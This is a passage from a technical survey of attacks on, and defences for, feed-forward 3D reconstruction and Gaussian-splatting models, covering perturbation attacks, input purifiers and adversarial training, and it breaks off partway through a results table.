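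Strong blur is also a problem for per-scene optimisation, even with correct cameras. The best of five methods designed for blurred photographs beat ordinary 3DGS by less than 1 dB on new views, and several did worse. *NTIRE 2026 3D Restoration and Reconstruction in Real-world Adverse Conditions* (2026) describes a follow-up competition that used seven RealX3D scenes for low light and seven for smoke, and it reports significant progress over earlier methods.

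### Ten photographs around a building

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Wider Views Fail*, tested viewpoint instead of image quality. They used Google Earth Studio to render views of a building in downtown Toronto and the Transamerica Pyramid in San Francisco. They gave each model ten views, evenly spaced along an arc around the building, and widened the arc from 30 to 360 degrees. Neighbouring views were about 3 degrees apart on the shortest arc and at least 36 degrees on the full circle.

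A wider arc shows more of the building but leaves less overlap between neighbouring views. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues report precision and recall. Precision is the share of the predicted surface that lies close to the reference surface, so it falls when a model adds surfaces that don't exist. Recall is the share of the reference surface that lies close to the predicted surface, so it falls when the model leaves out parts of the building. "Close" means within 1% of the diagonal of the building's bounding box.

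The table gives precision / recall in percent. Pi3X is an extended version of Pi3.

| Arc | VGGT, Toronto | Pi3X, Toronto | VGGT-Ω, Toronto | VGGT, Pyramid | Pi3X, Pyramid | VGGT-Ω, Pyramid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 93 / 66 | 96 / 77 | 97 / 70 | 84 / 40 | 99 / 60 | 99 / 64 |
| 90° | 71 / 62 | 44 / 66 | 87 / 83 | 65 / 58 | 95 / 71 | 100 / 70 |
| 135° | 47 / 76 | 8 / 46 | 83 / 84 | 56 / 33 | 61 / 80 | 99 / 82 |
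| 180° | 6 / 27 | 9 / 43 | 80 / 85 | 18 / 21 | 21 / 36 | 96 / 87 |
| 360° | 16 / 49 | 9 / 43 | 83 / 89 | 8 / 13 | 10 / 32 | 94 / 96 |

On the shortest arc, the main fault was missing surface, which was unavoidable because no camera saw the back of the building. At 135 degrees, VGGT covered more of the Toronto building than at 30 degrees, but over half of the surface it predicted had no counterpart in the reference. At 180 degrees, VGGT and Pi3X failed on both buildings.

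Much of the invented surface is real surface reconstructed in the wrong place. VGGT and Pi3X produced several displaced copies of the same building, with parts of the façade still recognisable, which is an effect of wrong camera poses. Users get no direct warning of a pose error because, as *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) points out, VGGT and similar models give a confidence for each pixel but none for the camera pose.

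VGGT-Ω kept each building in one piece at every angle. Li and colleagues made the reference surfaces by running VGGT-Ω on 70 views, so its scores partly measure its consistency with its own output. This could make VGGT-Ω look more accurate than it is, but it can't explain the other models' collapse, because the duplicate buildings are plain to see. The test also covers only two buildings and can't separate the effect of a large rotation from that of a small overlap.

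Splatting models have both kinds of error too. *InfiniSplat v2* (2026) found 36,125 floating points in a set of synthetic indoor scenes, counting only predicted points that at least two cameras could see through and that matched no observed surface. A splatting model can hide such a point by making its Gaussian transparent, but this does not move the surface to the right place. The model can also leave a hole in areas that no camera covered.

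### Why a model fills in what it cannot see

*On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that reconstruction networks both work out geometry from matches between photographs and rely on what scenes usually look like.

They began with a basic rule of two-view geometry. If a point appears at position $x_1$ in one photograph and at $x_2$ in another, then

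$$x_2^{\top}F\,x_1=0$$

where the 3 × 3 matrix $F$ depends only on the two cameras. The rule confines the match for any point to a single line in the other photograph. Nobody trains DUSt3R, VGGT or Depth Anything 3 to output $F$, but Bratulić and colleagues could recover it from the internal activity of all three with a small added network. In VGGT, this became possible around layers 12 to 14 of 24, just after the layers in which attention heads link matching patches. Disabling just four of those heads in one layer badly damaged VGGT's camera estimates, while disabling random heads in early or late layers had little effect. So these models do use matching.

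In the next experiment, Bratulić and colleagues used 40 scenes with synthetic objects and painted white patches over parts of one of two photographs. About half of VGGT's attention heads still linked the hidden parts to their true positions. VGGT's geometric error rose only slightly, while a classical solver got clearly worse, whether its matches came from a hand-designed or a learned method. They suggest that this ability comes from DINOv2, the image network VGGT builds on, because it was trained partly to restore masked patches.

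Filling in missing information can help or mislead. In this test, the surroundings of each patch remained visible, the viewpoints were only 10 to 25 degrees apart, and the objects were everyday things such as chairs and cars, so a plausible guess was usually right. But when only one photograph shows a surface, matching cannot determine its depth, and the model has to supply a plausible answer. Bratulić and colleagues say that VGGT "hallucinates missing correspondences", but they tested only VGGT and measured links inside the network, not false surfaces in its output.

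*Can These Views Be One Scene?* (2026) gave two reconstruction models, one of them VGGT, pairs of generated images with no visible overlap. Both models returned many matches between unrelated patches, and the matches fitted together with little geometric error. Low error is therefore weak evidence that two photographs show the same place. However, *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers* (2025) found that VGGT tends to give irrelevant photographs less weight, which provides some protection against them.

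Learned knowledge cannot help when a scene contains no clues. When Bratulić and colleagues arranged identical objects in a circle, VGGT could use uneven lighting to tell the directions apart. With symmetrical lighting, it and every other method failed. The printed disc exploits the same weakness.

### What grows with scale in VGGT-Ω

The abstract of *VGGT-Ω* states that the accuracy and robustness of feed-forward models "scale predictably with model capacity and data size". To support this, Wang and colleagues measured point error, the distance between predicted and true points, averaged over six standard datasets. As the training set grew from about 2,000 to 2 million sequences, the error fell from 0.275 to 0.073. If the improvement follows a power law, as they suggest, then

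$$\text{error}\propto N^{-0.19}$$

where $N$ is the number of sequences. Each tenfold increase in data removes about 36% of the error, and halving the error takes nearly 40 times as much data. Larger models, from 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, also did better.

The six datasets include static rooms, widely spaced views and scenes with moving people, so the result shows that the model works on a broader range of scenes. Robustness here means good accuracy across varied datasets. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy drops when noise, blur or smoke is added to the test images, and they did not run an attack. A longer version of the paper also lists robustness as an advantage of feed-forward models over traditional pipelines, but there too it does not mean resistance to perturbations.

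Higher accuracy on clean photographs doesn't guarantee a smaller drop on degraded ones. In RealX3D, Depth Anything 3 estimated poses most accurately on clean photographs but lost the most accuracy when conditions got worse. Liu and colleagues could not test VGGT-Ω, which did not exist yet. Its training included random blurring, but Wang and colleagues also discarded clips with extreme motion blur before annotating their training videos. The wide-viewpoint test supports Wang and colleagues' claim for one kind of difficulty, although Li and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra data or the new architecture made the difference.

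### Random damage and chosen damage

A model can do well on all these benchmarks and still fail under attack, because chance rarely finds the most harmful change. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes by roughly $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. If each pixel value moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$. If an attacker picks each direction to match the gradient, all the effects add up:

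$$\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1\ \le\ \sqrt{n}\;\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixel values, which is 393,216 for two colour photographs of 256 × 256 pixels. The attacker's advantage can therefore reach a factor of about 627. The true factor is smaller because some pixels matter more than others and real models are not linear over the whole budget.

In the *Geometry Cloak* tests, an optimised perturbation did far more damage than random noise four times as strong. In the MVAP-G tests on VGGT, the attack also did much more harm than random noise.

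The size of a change to the photographs does not reliably predict the harm it does. When Liu and colleagues fitted 3DGS to the low-light photographs, the renders had a PSNR of 6.6 dB against the well-lit originals, a root-mean-square difference of about 47% of the pixel range. The dark photographs must differ from the originals by a similar amount, yet VGGT's pose score fell only from 86.1 to 81.9. MVAP-G changed its photographs by only about 3% of the range, but made VGGT's reconstruction of the whole scene collapse almost to a point.

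RealX3D compares predictions with a laser scan, whereas the studies of attacks on VGGT compared the model's output with its own output from clean photographs. RealX3D also scores cameras and surfaces separately, while a low PSNR in *AdvSplat* could come from errors in either. It measures the kind of damage that ordinary users produce, so an alarm that tried to catch attacks by rejecting every reconstruction with shifted cameras or duplicated surfaces would also reject reconstructions from customers' photographs that were smoky, out of focus or taken too far apart.

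## Filtering and purifying the input images

A service can filter the input images before they reach any reconstruction model, without retraining it. So far, research on such filters for Gaussian splatting has focused on per-scene optimisation and on a single attack, which increases the computation needed to reconstruct a scene. Researchers have reported good results for three defences against this attack. Whether these defences would help a feed-forward model depends on how the attack works and how much of the protection comes from per-scene optimisation.

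### An attack on computing cost

Per-scene optimisation adds Gaussians where the fit is poor and deletes those that have become almost transparent. Photographs full of fine texture therefore produce more Gaussians, which take more memory and time. *Poison-splat* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) exploits this by adding false texture to the photographs.

An attacker can't compute a gradient of the number of Gaussians, because adding one is an abrupt step. Lu and colleagues found that the number rises with the total variation of the images, and they maximised that instead:

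$$S_{TV}(V)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(V_{i+1,j}-V_{i,j})^2+(V_{i,j+1}-V_{i,j})^2}$$

The attack increases an image's total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours fine, sharp texture. Altering each photograph separately worked poorly because the false textures disagreed between views, so the fit could not turn them into detail. The full attack therefore fits its own 3DGS model. It renders a view from this model, increases the total variation of the render, keeps the result within ε of the original photograph, and trains the model on it. The false texture gradually becomes part of a consistent 3D scene.

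At ε = 16/255, the attack raised the number of Gaussians in a room scene from 1.5 to 7.1 million. Peak memory rose from 12 to 46 GB and fitting time from 25 to 48 minutes. A server with 24 GB graphics cards would run out of memory. With no limit on the changes to the images, peak memory for a synthetic ship scene rose from 3.7 to 81 GB. The attack also lowers image quality, because the fitted scene reproduces the false texture.

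### Discarding the finest detail

*DefenseSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as *AdvSplat*, defends against this attack. It uses a wavelet transform to split each photograph into four bands. One holds the coarse content, much like a half-size copy of the picture, and the other three hold fine horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. On Mip-NeRF 360, the attack reduced the rate at which points matched between views by 20% in the fine bands but by only 5% in the coarse band. The defence sets the three fine bands to zero, then reverses the transform to rebuild the picture.

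Some false texture survives in the coarse band, and here the defence relies on the fitting process. When many photographs disagree about a surface, no single scene can reproduce them all, so the fit settles on a blurred compromise. Textures that do agree between views tend to produce long, thin Gaussians, which the defence discourages with an extra loss:

$$\mathcal L_{scale}=\max(0,\ \nu-\tau)$$

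Here $\nu$ is the normalised variance of a Gaussian's three axis lengths and $\tau$ is a threshold. Small round Gaussians and large flat ones stay below the threshold, so the penalty does not apply to them.

The table gives PSNR in decibels, with the attack at 16/255.

| Dataset | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, defended | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mip-NeRF 360 | 25.18 | 27.47 | 29.06 | 28.79 |
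| Tanks and Temples | 24.88 | 26.42 | 28.06 | 27.33 |
| LLFF | 25.04 | 27.63 | 31.29 | 28.34 |

On Mip-NeRF 360, the defence recovered about three-fifths of the lost quality and reduced the number of Gaussians from 5.9 million to 2.2 million, fewer than the 2.6 million in an undefended fit to clean photographs. Most of the gain came from the filter, since the score was still 27.32 dB without the penalty on thin Gaussians. A more selective filter, which kept fine detail where it matched the neighbouring view, reached only 27.49 dB.

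The filter lowered quality on clean photographs by 0.3 dB on Mip-NeRF 360 but by 3 dB on LLFF. Resolution may explain the difference. Qiao and colleagues prepared the LLFF attack at a quarter of the original resolution, and the finest band of a smaller picture holds more of the visible detail. Feed-forward splatting models often take images of only 256 × 256 pixels, so the same filter could reduce their quality at least as much, though nobody has measured this.

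The filter also becomes less effective as the attack gets stronger. On two scenes from Tanks and Temples, the score with the filter fell from 25.0 dB at an attack strength of 16/255 to 19.4 dB at 64/255. At 64/255, the coarse band lost 19% of its matches, so a much larger part of the attack was in that band, where the filter could not remove it.

### Detecting and repairing attacked images

DefenseSplat filters every photograph, so clean images lose detail too. *RemedyGS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first uses a small neural network to classify each image as clean or attacked. Only the images classified as attacked go to a second network, the purifier, which tries to restore the original.

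To train both networks, Li and colleagues ran Poison-splat on 320 scenes from DL3DV and collected a million pairs of clean and attacked images. The purifier learns to minimise the difference between its output and the clean image. Minimising this difference alone produces blurry images, so a third network learns to tell purified images from clean ones, and the purifier also learns to fool it. This is the technique used in generative adversarial networks. Li and colleagues call it "adversarial training", which is also the name of a separate defence.

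The table compares RemedyGS with two simple defences, averaged over Mip-NeRF 360.

| Condition | PSNR (dB) | Gaussians (millions) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 27.5 | 3.2 | 12.1 |
| Attack, no defence | 24.7 | 7.0 | 24.0 |
| Attack, photographs blurred | 26.4 | 1.7 | 9.1 |
| Attack, number of Gaussians capped | 22.6 | 3.8 | 13.2 |
| Attack, RemedyGS | 27.3 | 2.5 | 10.6 |

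RemedyGS almost restored the clean result. Capping the number of Gaussians made the pictures worse than the attack alone did, because the program used its limited supply to represent false texture.

The loss of reconstruction quality on clean photographs depends on how often the detector is wrong. Its accuracy was 99% on Mip-NeRF 360, 97% on synthetic objects and 94% on Tanks and Temples. The score for a clean synthetic chair stayed at 35.8 dB, while the score for a ficus plant fell by 1.1 dB, presumably because the detector flagged some of its images. Li and colleagues report this comparison for only four scenes, none from Tanks and Temples, where the detector was least accurate.

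The figures comparing RemedyGS with blurring on clean photographs look doubtful. With blurring, the ficus scored 22.9 dB from clean photographs and 31.4 dB from attacked ones. Blurring should not work that much better on attacked photographs, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of having a detector.

When Li and colleagues left 10% of a scene's attacked images unpurified, the computation required stayed close to that for a clean scene, presumably because the other 90% outweighed them. With only two input images, however, failing to purify one would leave half the input untreated.

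### Pruning narrow Gaussians

The third defence leaves the photographs alone and removes suspicious Gaussians during fitting. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Defense Against Resource-Targeting Attack in 3D Gaussian Splatting*, start from the fact that a Gaussian needs to be narrow to represent fine detail. They give each Gaussian the weight

$$W=\left(1-e^{-2\pi^2t^2\sigma_{\min}^2}\right)^{\alpha}$$

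where $\sigma_{\min}$ is its width in its narrowest direction, $t=8$ is a reference frequency and $\alpha=2$. With these settings, a Gaussian 0.05 units wide gets a weight of 0.92, and one 0.01 units wide gets 0.014. The program multiplies the weight by the number of camera rays that hit the Gaussian. Every 100 steps it deletes the 3 to 5% with the lowest scores. A large flat Gaussian on a smooth wall is also narrow in one direction, so only its ray count protects it.

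A second component examines the renders. It divides the energy of their fine detail into 36 sectors by direction and applies the loss

$$\mathcal L_{ani}=1+\frac{1}{\log 36}\sum_{b=1}^{36}P_b\log P_b$$

where $P_b$ is the share of the energy in sector $b$. The loss is 0 when the energy is spread evenly and 1 when it all lies in one direction. Chen and colleagues chose it because the attack's noise favours certain directions while clean photographs are roughly even. Bookshelves, fences and window blinds also have strongly directional detail, however, and the loss could suppress some of it.

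On attacked Mip-NeRF 360 scenes, Spectral Defense cut the average number of Gaussians from 7.0 million to 1.9 million and peak memory from 24.4 to 11.5 GB. On clean photographs, it also cut one outdoor scene from 5.8 million to 1.3 million Gaussians, which might well remove real detail. Chen and colleagues describe the quality on clean photographs as competitive, but their main results for those photographs give only Gaussian counts and memory.

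None of the three studies compares its defence with the other two. A rough comparison is possible because all three include the bonsai scene from Mip-NeRF 360, and the attack reduced that scene's image quality by a similar amount in each study.

| Defence | PSNR attacked (dB) | PSNR defended (dB) | Gaussians attacked (millions) | Gaussians defended (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefenseSplat | 27.4 | 30.8 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
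| RemedyGS | 27.0 | 31.3 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Spectral Defense | 27.1 | 29.1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |

Li and colleagues measured 32.3 dB for this scene with clean photographs. Cleaning the images recovered more quality than pruning the scene, though all three defences controlled the number of Gaussians.

### What the adaptive attack was built to defeat

Li and colleagues designed an adaptive version of Poison-splat, which Qiao and colleagues later used to test DefenseSplat. It maximises

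$$S_{TV}(V)+\beta\,I(V_{clean};V)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the clean and attacked images, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The second term keeps the attacked images close to the clean ones, which should make them harder to detect. But the formula contains neither the detector's verdict nor the purifier's output. An attacker with copies of both networks could compute gradients through them and search for false texture that survives, as Tramèr and colleagues did with other defences.

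The adaptive attack was also no stronger than ordinary Poison-splat against an undefended chair, producing 0.90 to 0.93 million Gaussians compared with 0.94 million. RemedyGS raised the chair's PSNR from 28.4 to 33.3 dB at $\beta=1$, which is still below the 35.8 dB obtained from clean photographs.

DefenseSplat did much worse at restoring image quality. For the chair at $\beta=1$, it reduced the number of Gaussians from 890,000 to 201,000 and peak memory from 6.1 to 2.3 GB, but PSNR rose only from 30.1 to 30.3 dB, against 39.1 dB for the clean scene. SSIM rose from 0.35 to 0.41, against 0.99 for the clean scene. The defence would have kept the server running, but the reconstructed chair would still have been noisy. Qiao and colleagues attribute part of the low quality to the 36,000 attack steps they used; Li and colleagues had not reported how many they ran.

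This attack wasn't designed against the wavelet filter either. The filter is a fixed linear operation $\Phi$, so an attacker could maximise $S_{TV}(\Phi(V))$, the total variation that remains after filtering. The attack would then produce slightly coarser texture, which should need fewer Gaussians, so the filter might still limit the amount of computation. It would offer no such protection against an attacker who wants to ruin the picture.

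Chen and colleagues report no adaptive attack on Spectral Defense in their main results. An obvious one would spread the false texture evenly over all directions to avoid the directional penalty.

### What carries over to feed-forward models

Poison-splat has no direct counterpart for most feed-forward models, because they produce one Gaussian per input pixel whatever the photograph shows. AnySplat merges neighbouring Gaussians to save memory. An attacker might prevent some of the merging, but the total could not exceed one per pixel. The defences' large savings in memory and time therefore matter little for these models, and their value depends on whether they would restore image quality.

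With a feed-forward model, DefenseSplat would lose the benefit of fitting, which blurs away disagreements between views. Averaging the model's renders would not replace that step, as the proof about consistency checks showed. With only two photographs, there is also no majority of views to correct a false texture.

In the DefenseSplat tests, Qiao and colleagues also paired the attacked photographs with camera poses computed from the clean ones, which protected the poses from the attack. A pose-free model would not have that protection.

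Spectral Defense depends even more on fitting, because it alternates between deleting Gaussians and adjusting the rest. A program could delete narrow Gaussians from a feed-forward model's output, but nothing would then adjust the others to fill the gaps.

RemedyGS would be the easiest defence to adapt to feed-forward models, since its networks work on single images and run before fitting begins. However, they were trained to recognise the texture that Poison-splat adds, and attacks on feed-forward models leave other patterns, so RemedyGS would need new training pairs. The generator that Song and colleagues built to attack VGGT could produce these quickly. A purifier trained that way might still fail against PGD or a printed disc.

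### A calculation: how much of a perturbation survives

The wavelet filter works against Poison-splat because that attack maximises total variation, which increases with fine texture. *AdvSplat* (Qiao et al.) introduced black-box attacks that search only the nine lowest frequencies of each 8 × 8 block, and a short calculation shows that the filter affects these frequencies differently from fine texture.

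The calculation uses the Haar wavelet, the simplest kind. Keeping only the coarse band after one level of the transform replaces each 2 × 2 square of pixels with its average. If the perturbation is white noise, each average combines four independent values, so 25% of the energy (the sum of squares) remains.

Along one axis of a block, the patterns that the black-box attacks use have the form

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2i+1)k}{16}\right),\qquad i=0,\dots,7,\quad k=0,1,2$$

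Averaging neighbouring pairs of pixels leaves a fraction $\cos^2(\pi k/16)$ of the energy, which is 1, 0.962 and 0.854 for the three values of $k$. If the perturbation's energy is spread evenly over the nine combinations, and the 2 × 2 squares line up with the blocks, the fraction that survives in two dimensions is

$$\left(\frac{1+0.962+0.854}{3}\right)^2\approx 0.88$$

The filter therefore removes 75% of white noise but only about 12% of this low-frequency perturbation.

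The real attacks differ from this ideal case because their clipping and sign steps add some fine detail. For a random mixture of the nine patterns, a single sign step lowers the surviving share to about 75%, and repeated steps and clipping would change it again.

An attacker who knew about the filter could avoid nearly all of the loss by making the perturbation constant within each 2 × 2 square, because the filter would then leave it unchanged. In a 256 × 256 colour photograph, the attacker could still choose 49,152 values, more than the 27,648 that the black-box search uses.

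A perturbation's energy is only a rough guide to the damage it does, because the damage can depend on details that contain little of that energy. Halving the resolution, which is similar to applying this filter, undid most of the effect of Geometry Cloak on a single-image Gaussian model. Geometry Cloak's perturbation was not designed to survive resizing, so the result is evidence for simple filters only against attackers who don't expect them.

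### Cleaning features inside the network

A purifier can also work on the network's internal features instead of its input images. *Geometry-Aware Representation Denoising for Robust Multi-view 3D Reconstruction* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces GARD, which does this for Depth Anything 3. GARD is the closest existing design to a purifier for feed-forward reconstruction, but it targets motion blur.

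GARD leaves the reconstruction model's weights unchanged and adds a denoiser at layer 18 of its 40-layer encoder. By that point the network has begun to combine information from different photographs, so the denoiser can use a sharp view to repair a blurred one. Training uses pairs of features from blurred and sharp versions of the same photographs. It mixes them as

$$z_s=(1-s)\,(z_{blur}+0.3\,\epsilon)+s\,z_{sharp}$$

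where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $s$ runs from 0 to 1. The denoiser learns which way to move from any point on this path to reach the sharp features. When the model runs, the denoiser takes several such steps, and the remaining layers of the encoder continue from the result. A second loss trains the denoiser's attention to link patches that show the same part of the scene.

Kim and colleagues compared GARD with first restoring the images using methods such as Restormer, a network that restores each photograph separately. The table gives the pose score AUC@30, out of 100. All columns except the last show results with ten photographs.

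| Dataset | Sharp | Blurred | Blurred, Restormer first | Blurred, GARD | Blurred, GARD, 4 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRoom | 96.7 | 32.9 | 26.7 | 67.2 | 63.6 |
| ETH3D | 84.7 | 61.4 | 57.7 | 74.7 | 35.8 |
| DTU | 98.7 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 92.4 | 84.3 |
| 7Scenes | 86.9 | 51.4 | 75.1 | 84.7 | 71.6 |
| ScanNet++ | 93.0 | 71.0 | 76.1 | 87.5 | 60.1 |

GARD improved the poses on every dataset, whereas restoring the images first made the poses worse on two. A restorer that works on one image at a time can sharpen the same edge in slightly different places, which makes the views harder to match. Input purification in general could have the same problem, because an image can look better and still give a worse reconstruction.

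Precise poses were harder to recover. On HiRoom, the stricter AUC@5 score fell from 87.2 to 4.1 with blur, and GARD raised it only to 12.0. Even with GARD, the surfaces were also much worse than those from sharp photographs. On ScanNet++, the F1 score for the point cloud was 50.3 with sharp photographs, 24.1 with blurred ones and 35.8 with GARD.

With four photographs instead of ten, the pose score on ETH3D fell by more than half. Kim and colleagues don't report a four-view score without GARD, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the denoiser and how much from having fewer photographs. The splatting attacks usually use two photographs, which would give the denoiser even less information.

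The main GARD experiments don't include adversarial perturbations. The denoiser was trained to undo the effects of blur on the features, and an attack may change them in ways that training didn't cover. Retraining GARD on attacked photographs would be a natural next experiment.

### Diffusion models as purifiers

Diffusion purification usually adds enough random noise to an image to mask a perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained for this task. The model invents detail to replace whatever the noise destroyed. A classifier may still work if the object stays recognisable, but a reconstruction model compares exact patches between photographs, and the invented detail can differ from one photograph to the next when each is purified separately.

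The nearest test on 3D data is in *DefenseSplat*, where Qiao and colleagues used Difix3D+, a diffusion model that repairs faulty renders in one step, to clean photographs altered by Poison-splat before fitting a scene. On Mip-NeRF 360, LPIPS improved from 0.448 to 0.358, but PSNR fell from 25.2 dB without a defence to 24.5 dB, so the pictures looked more natural but matched the real scene less closely. Difix3D+ added wavy patterns to a carpet and removed real rust and tyre tread from a truck. Qiao and colleagues point out that it was trained on renders made from too few views, not on attacked photographs, so a diffusion model trained on such photographs might do better.

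Purifiers can look very effective in other fields. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) introduced one for models that answer questions about images. PGD at 8/255 cut accuracy from 76% to 27%, and the purifier raised it to 64%. Those figures are weak evidence of how well the purifier would work against an attacker who runs PGD through it too, or on a task that depends on fine texture.

No one appears to have published a test of a learned or diffusion-based purifier on a feed-forward reconstruction model under attack. Existing tests cover only simple image processing, namely the compression and resizing tests on Geometry Cloak and the band-stop filter that Gao and colleagues tried against their pixelSplat backdoor.

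The papers on Poison-splat, DefenseSplat and GARD link to public code that could be used in such a test. Those on RemedyGS and Spectral Defense give no link, so testing RemedyGS would mean generating the training pairs and training its networks again. DefenseSplat's filter takes only a few lines of code and has no weights to train, so it is the easiest of these defences to put in front of a feed-forward model and attack.

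## Training on perturbed images

Adversarial training changes the network itself by training it on photographs perturbed to degrade its output, whereas a filter in front of the network leaves it as fragile as before.

Nobody appears to have published a feed-forward splatting or point-map model, pose-free or pose-known, that was trained on perturbed images or has a proven guarantee against perturbations. Recent work on robustness addresses other problems. *SG-Splat* (2026) mixes true and predicted camera poses during training so that a pose-free model copes better with its own pose errors. The RobustVGGT variants in *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers* discard photographs that don't belong to the scene. The closest direct evidence on such training comes from a 2023 experiment on generalizable NeRFs.

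### The training objective

Adversarial training solves one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the set of input photographs, $\delta$ the perturbation added to them and $y$ the correct result. The inner problem holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and runs $K$ steps of PGD to find a harmful $\delta$. The outer problem then holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the weights once.

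For a splatting model, $y$ can be a real photograph from another viewpoint, and $L$ can be the loss from Qiao and colleagues' *AdvSplat*, the mean squared error plus 0.05 times LPIPS. For VGGT, $y$ holds the true cameras, depths and point maps. Wang and colleagues trained VGGT to output scenes of a standard size, so an attack that shrinks the whole scene raises VGGT's ordinary loss, and training on perturbed images would work against that attack.

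It would be a mistake to use an attacker's loss both to find the perturbations and to train the model. Fu and colleagues wrote their objective with the loss from their attack, which compares the model's render from perturbed photographs with its own render from clean ones. A model trained on that objective as written could reduce the loss to zero by rendering the same grey rectangle for every scene. The training loss needs to compare the model's output with real photographs or real geometry.

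*DefenseSplat* (Qiao et al.) rejects adversarial training for per-scene optimisation. Standard 3DGS has no fixed network to harden, because the number of Gaussians changes during fitting, and there is no clean copy of the user's photographs to use as a training target. Reversing Poison-splat's objective doesn't help, because reducing total variation blurs the scene.

None of this applies to a feed-forward model, because its weights are the same for every scene and its training set contains clean photographs. The developer does the extra training only once, and reconstruction afterwards takes no longer than before.

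### The cost in computing time

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, and the weight update needs one more of each. Training with $K$ attack steps therefore takes roughly $K+1$ times as much compute as standard training.

Training VGGT took nine days on 64 A100 GPUs. Starting from the finished model takes much less compute. *FlashVGGT* (2025), which makes VGGT faster, retrained only the attention layers in the middle of the network, about half of the parameters, in around 16 hours on four H800s. The table applies the multiple to both.

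| Attack steps per update | Multiple | VGGT from scratch, 64 A100s | Half of VGGT, 4 H800s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 days | 16 hours |
| 1 | 2 | 18 days | 32 hours |
| 3 | 4 | 36 days | 2.7 days |
| 10 | 11 | 99 days | 7.3 days |
| 50 | 51 | 459 days | 34 days |

The figures in the full training column are somewhat too high. An attack step needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights, which saves perhaps a quarter to a third of a pass, so training with ten steps would take closer to 8 times the compute of ordinary training than 11 times. The estimate for partial training may be too low, because FlashVGGT froze the image encoder and didn't need to send gradients back through it, but an attack must do so to reach the pixels.

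Even so, a university group could afford ten-step fine-tuning of half of VGGT, so cost doesn't explain why nobody has published a model hardened this way, though it does explain why nobody has hardened one from scratch.

Developers could also reduce the compute needed by attacking images in only one stage of training. VGGT-Ω was trained with 240,000 updates, 50,000 of them on unlabelled videos. In that stage, Wang and colleagues gave the same frames, with different random alterations, to a student network and to a slowly updated copy called the teacher, and trained the student to match the teacher's features, cameras and depths. A developer could instead give the teacher clean frames and the student frames perturbed to make it disagree with the teacher. With three attack steps per update in this stage alone, the whole run would take about 390,000 passes instead of 240,000, or 1.6 times as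 many. The attacked frames would need no 3D labels, but the student would inherit any mistakes the teacher makes on clean frames.

### The experiment on generalizable NeRFs

Fu and colleagues tried adversarial training on the models they had attacked with NeRFool. They trained GNT from scratch on perturbed photographs, with ε = 8/255 and a single attack step per update. They separately fine-tuned GNT and IBRNet on perturbed photographs of each test scene. The table gives average PSNR in decibels, over four LLFF scenes for training from scratch and eight for fine-tuning.

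| Model | Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNT | ordinary | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| GNT | adversarial | 24.4 | 22.0 |
| GNT | ordinary, then ordinary fine-tuning per scene | 27.4 | 12.4 |
| GNT | ordinary, then adversarial fine-tuning per scene | 27.7 | 26.9 |
| IBRNet | ordinary, then ordinary fine-tuning per scene | 26.0 | 12.6 |
| IBRNet | ordinary, then adversarial fine-tuning per scene | 25.7 | 25.4 |

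Adversarial training from the start recovered about two-thirds of the quality lost to the attack, but reduced quality on clean photographs by 1 dB. This loss ranged from 0.4 dB for a scene of horns to 2.2 dB for one of flowers.

Fine-tuning appears almost completely effective, but the tests provide little evidence about feed-forward use. The model trained on photographs of the same scene it was tested on, so it could have partly memorised the scene instead of learning to resist perturbations. A user who has two photographs and runs the network once cannot train it on the scene first. Adversarial fine-tuning also improved GNT's clean scores in seven of eight scenes and lowered them by 0.8 dB in the room scene, although Fu and colleagues write that it improved them in every scene.

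Fine-tuning on clean images raised IBRNet's clean scores but lowered its average under attack from 13.3 to 12.6 dB. The same method removed the *GhostSplat* backdoor when the learning rate was high enough, but it is not a general precaution because it offers no protection against perturbed photographs.

The test of GNT was reasonably demanding because NeRFool's standard attack runs for 500 steps. Classifiers trained with one attack step sometimes resist only that step and fail against longer attacks. However, each perturbation targeted a single viewpoint, with the same budget as in training. Fu and colleagues did not test the hardened models against their stronger attack, which targets many viewpoints. They also did not try an attack that works without gradients, which would show whether training had merely made the gradients less useful.

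GNT also takes its camera poses as input. It is an open question how far adversarial training would protect the cameras that a pose-free model predicts.

### Training on random noise

Training on random noise takes far less compute, since it needs no attack steps. In *DenoiseSplat*, Jiang, Li and Zhang (2026) trained a splatting model on noisy photographs, with clean ones as the target. The model follows MVSplat's design and needs camera poses. They split its output stage into two branches, one to predict each Gaussian's position, shape and opacity, and the other to predict its colour.

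For each scene from RealEstate10K, they picked one of four kinds of noise and applied it at the same strength to every view:

- Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each pixel value.
- Poisson noise imitates the grain of a sensor that has collected little light.
- Speckle noise is stronger where the picture is brighter.
- Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white.

The baselines are MVSplat trained on clean photographs and a pipeline that first denoises each photograph separately with the IDF network. Encoder time is the time the model needs to build a scene from two photographs, including any denoising.

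| Method | Input | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Encoder time |
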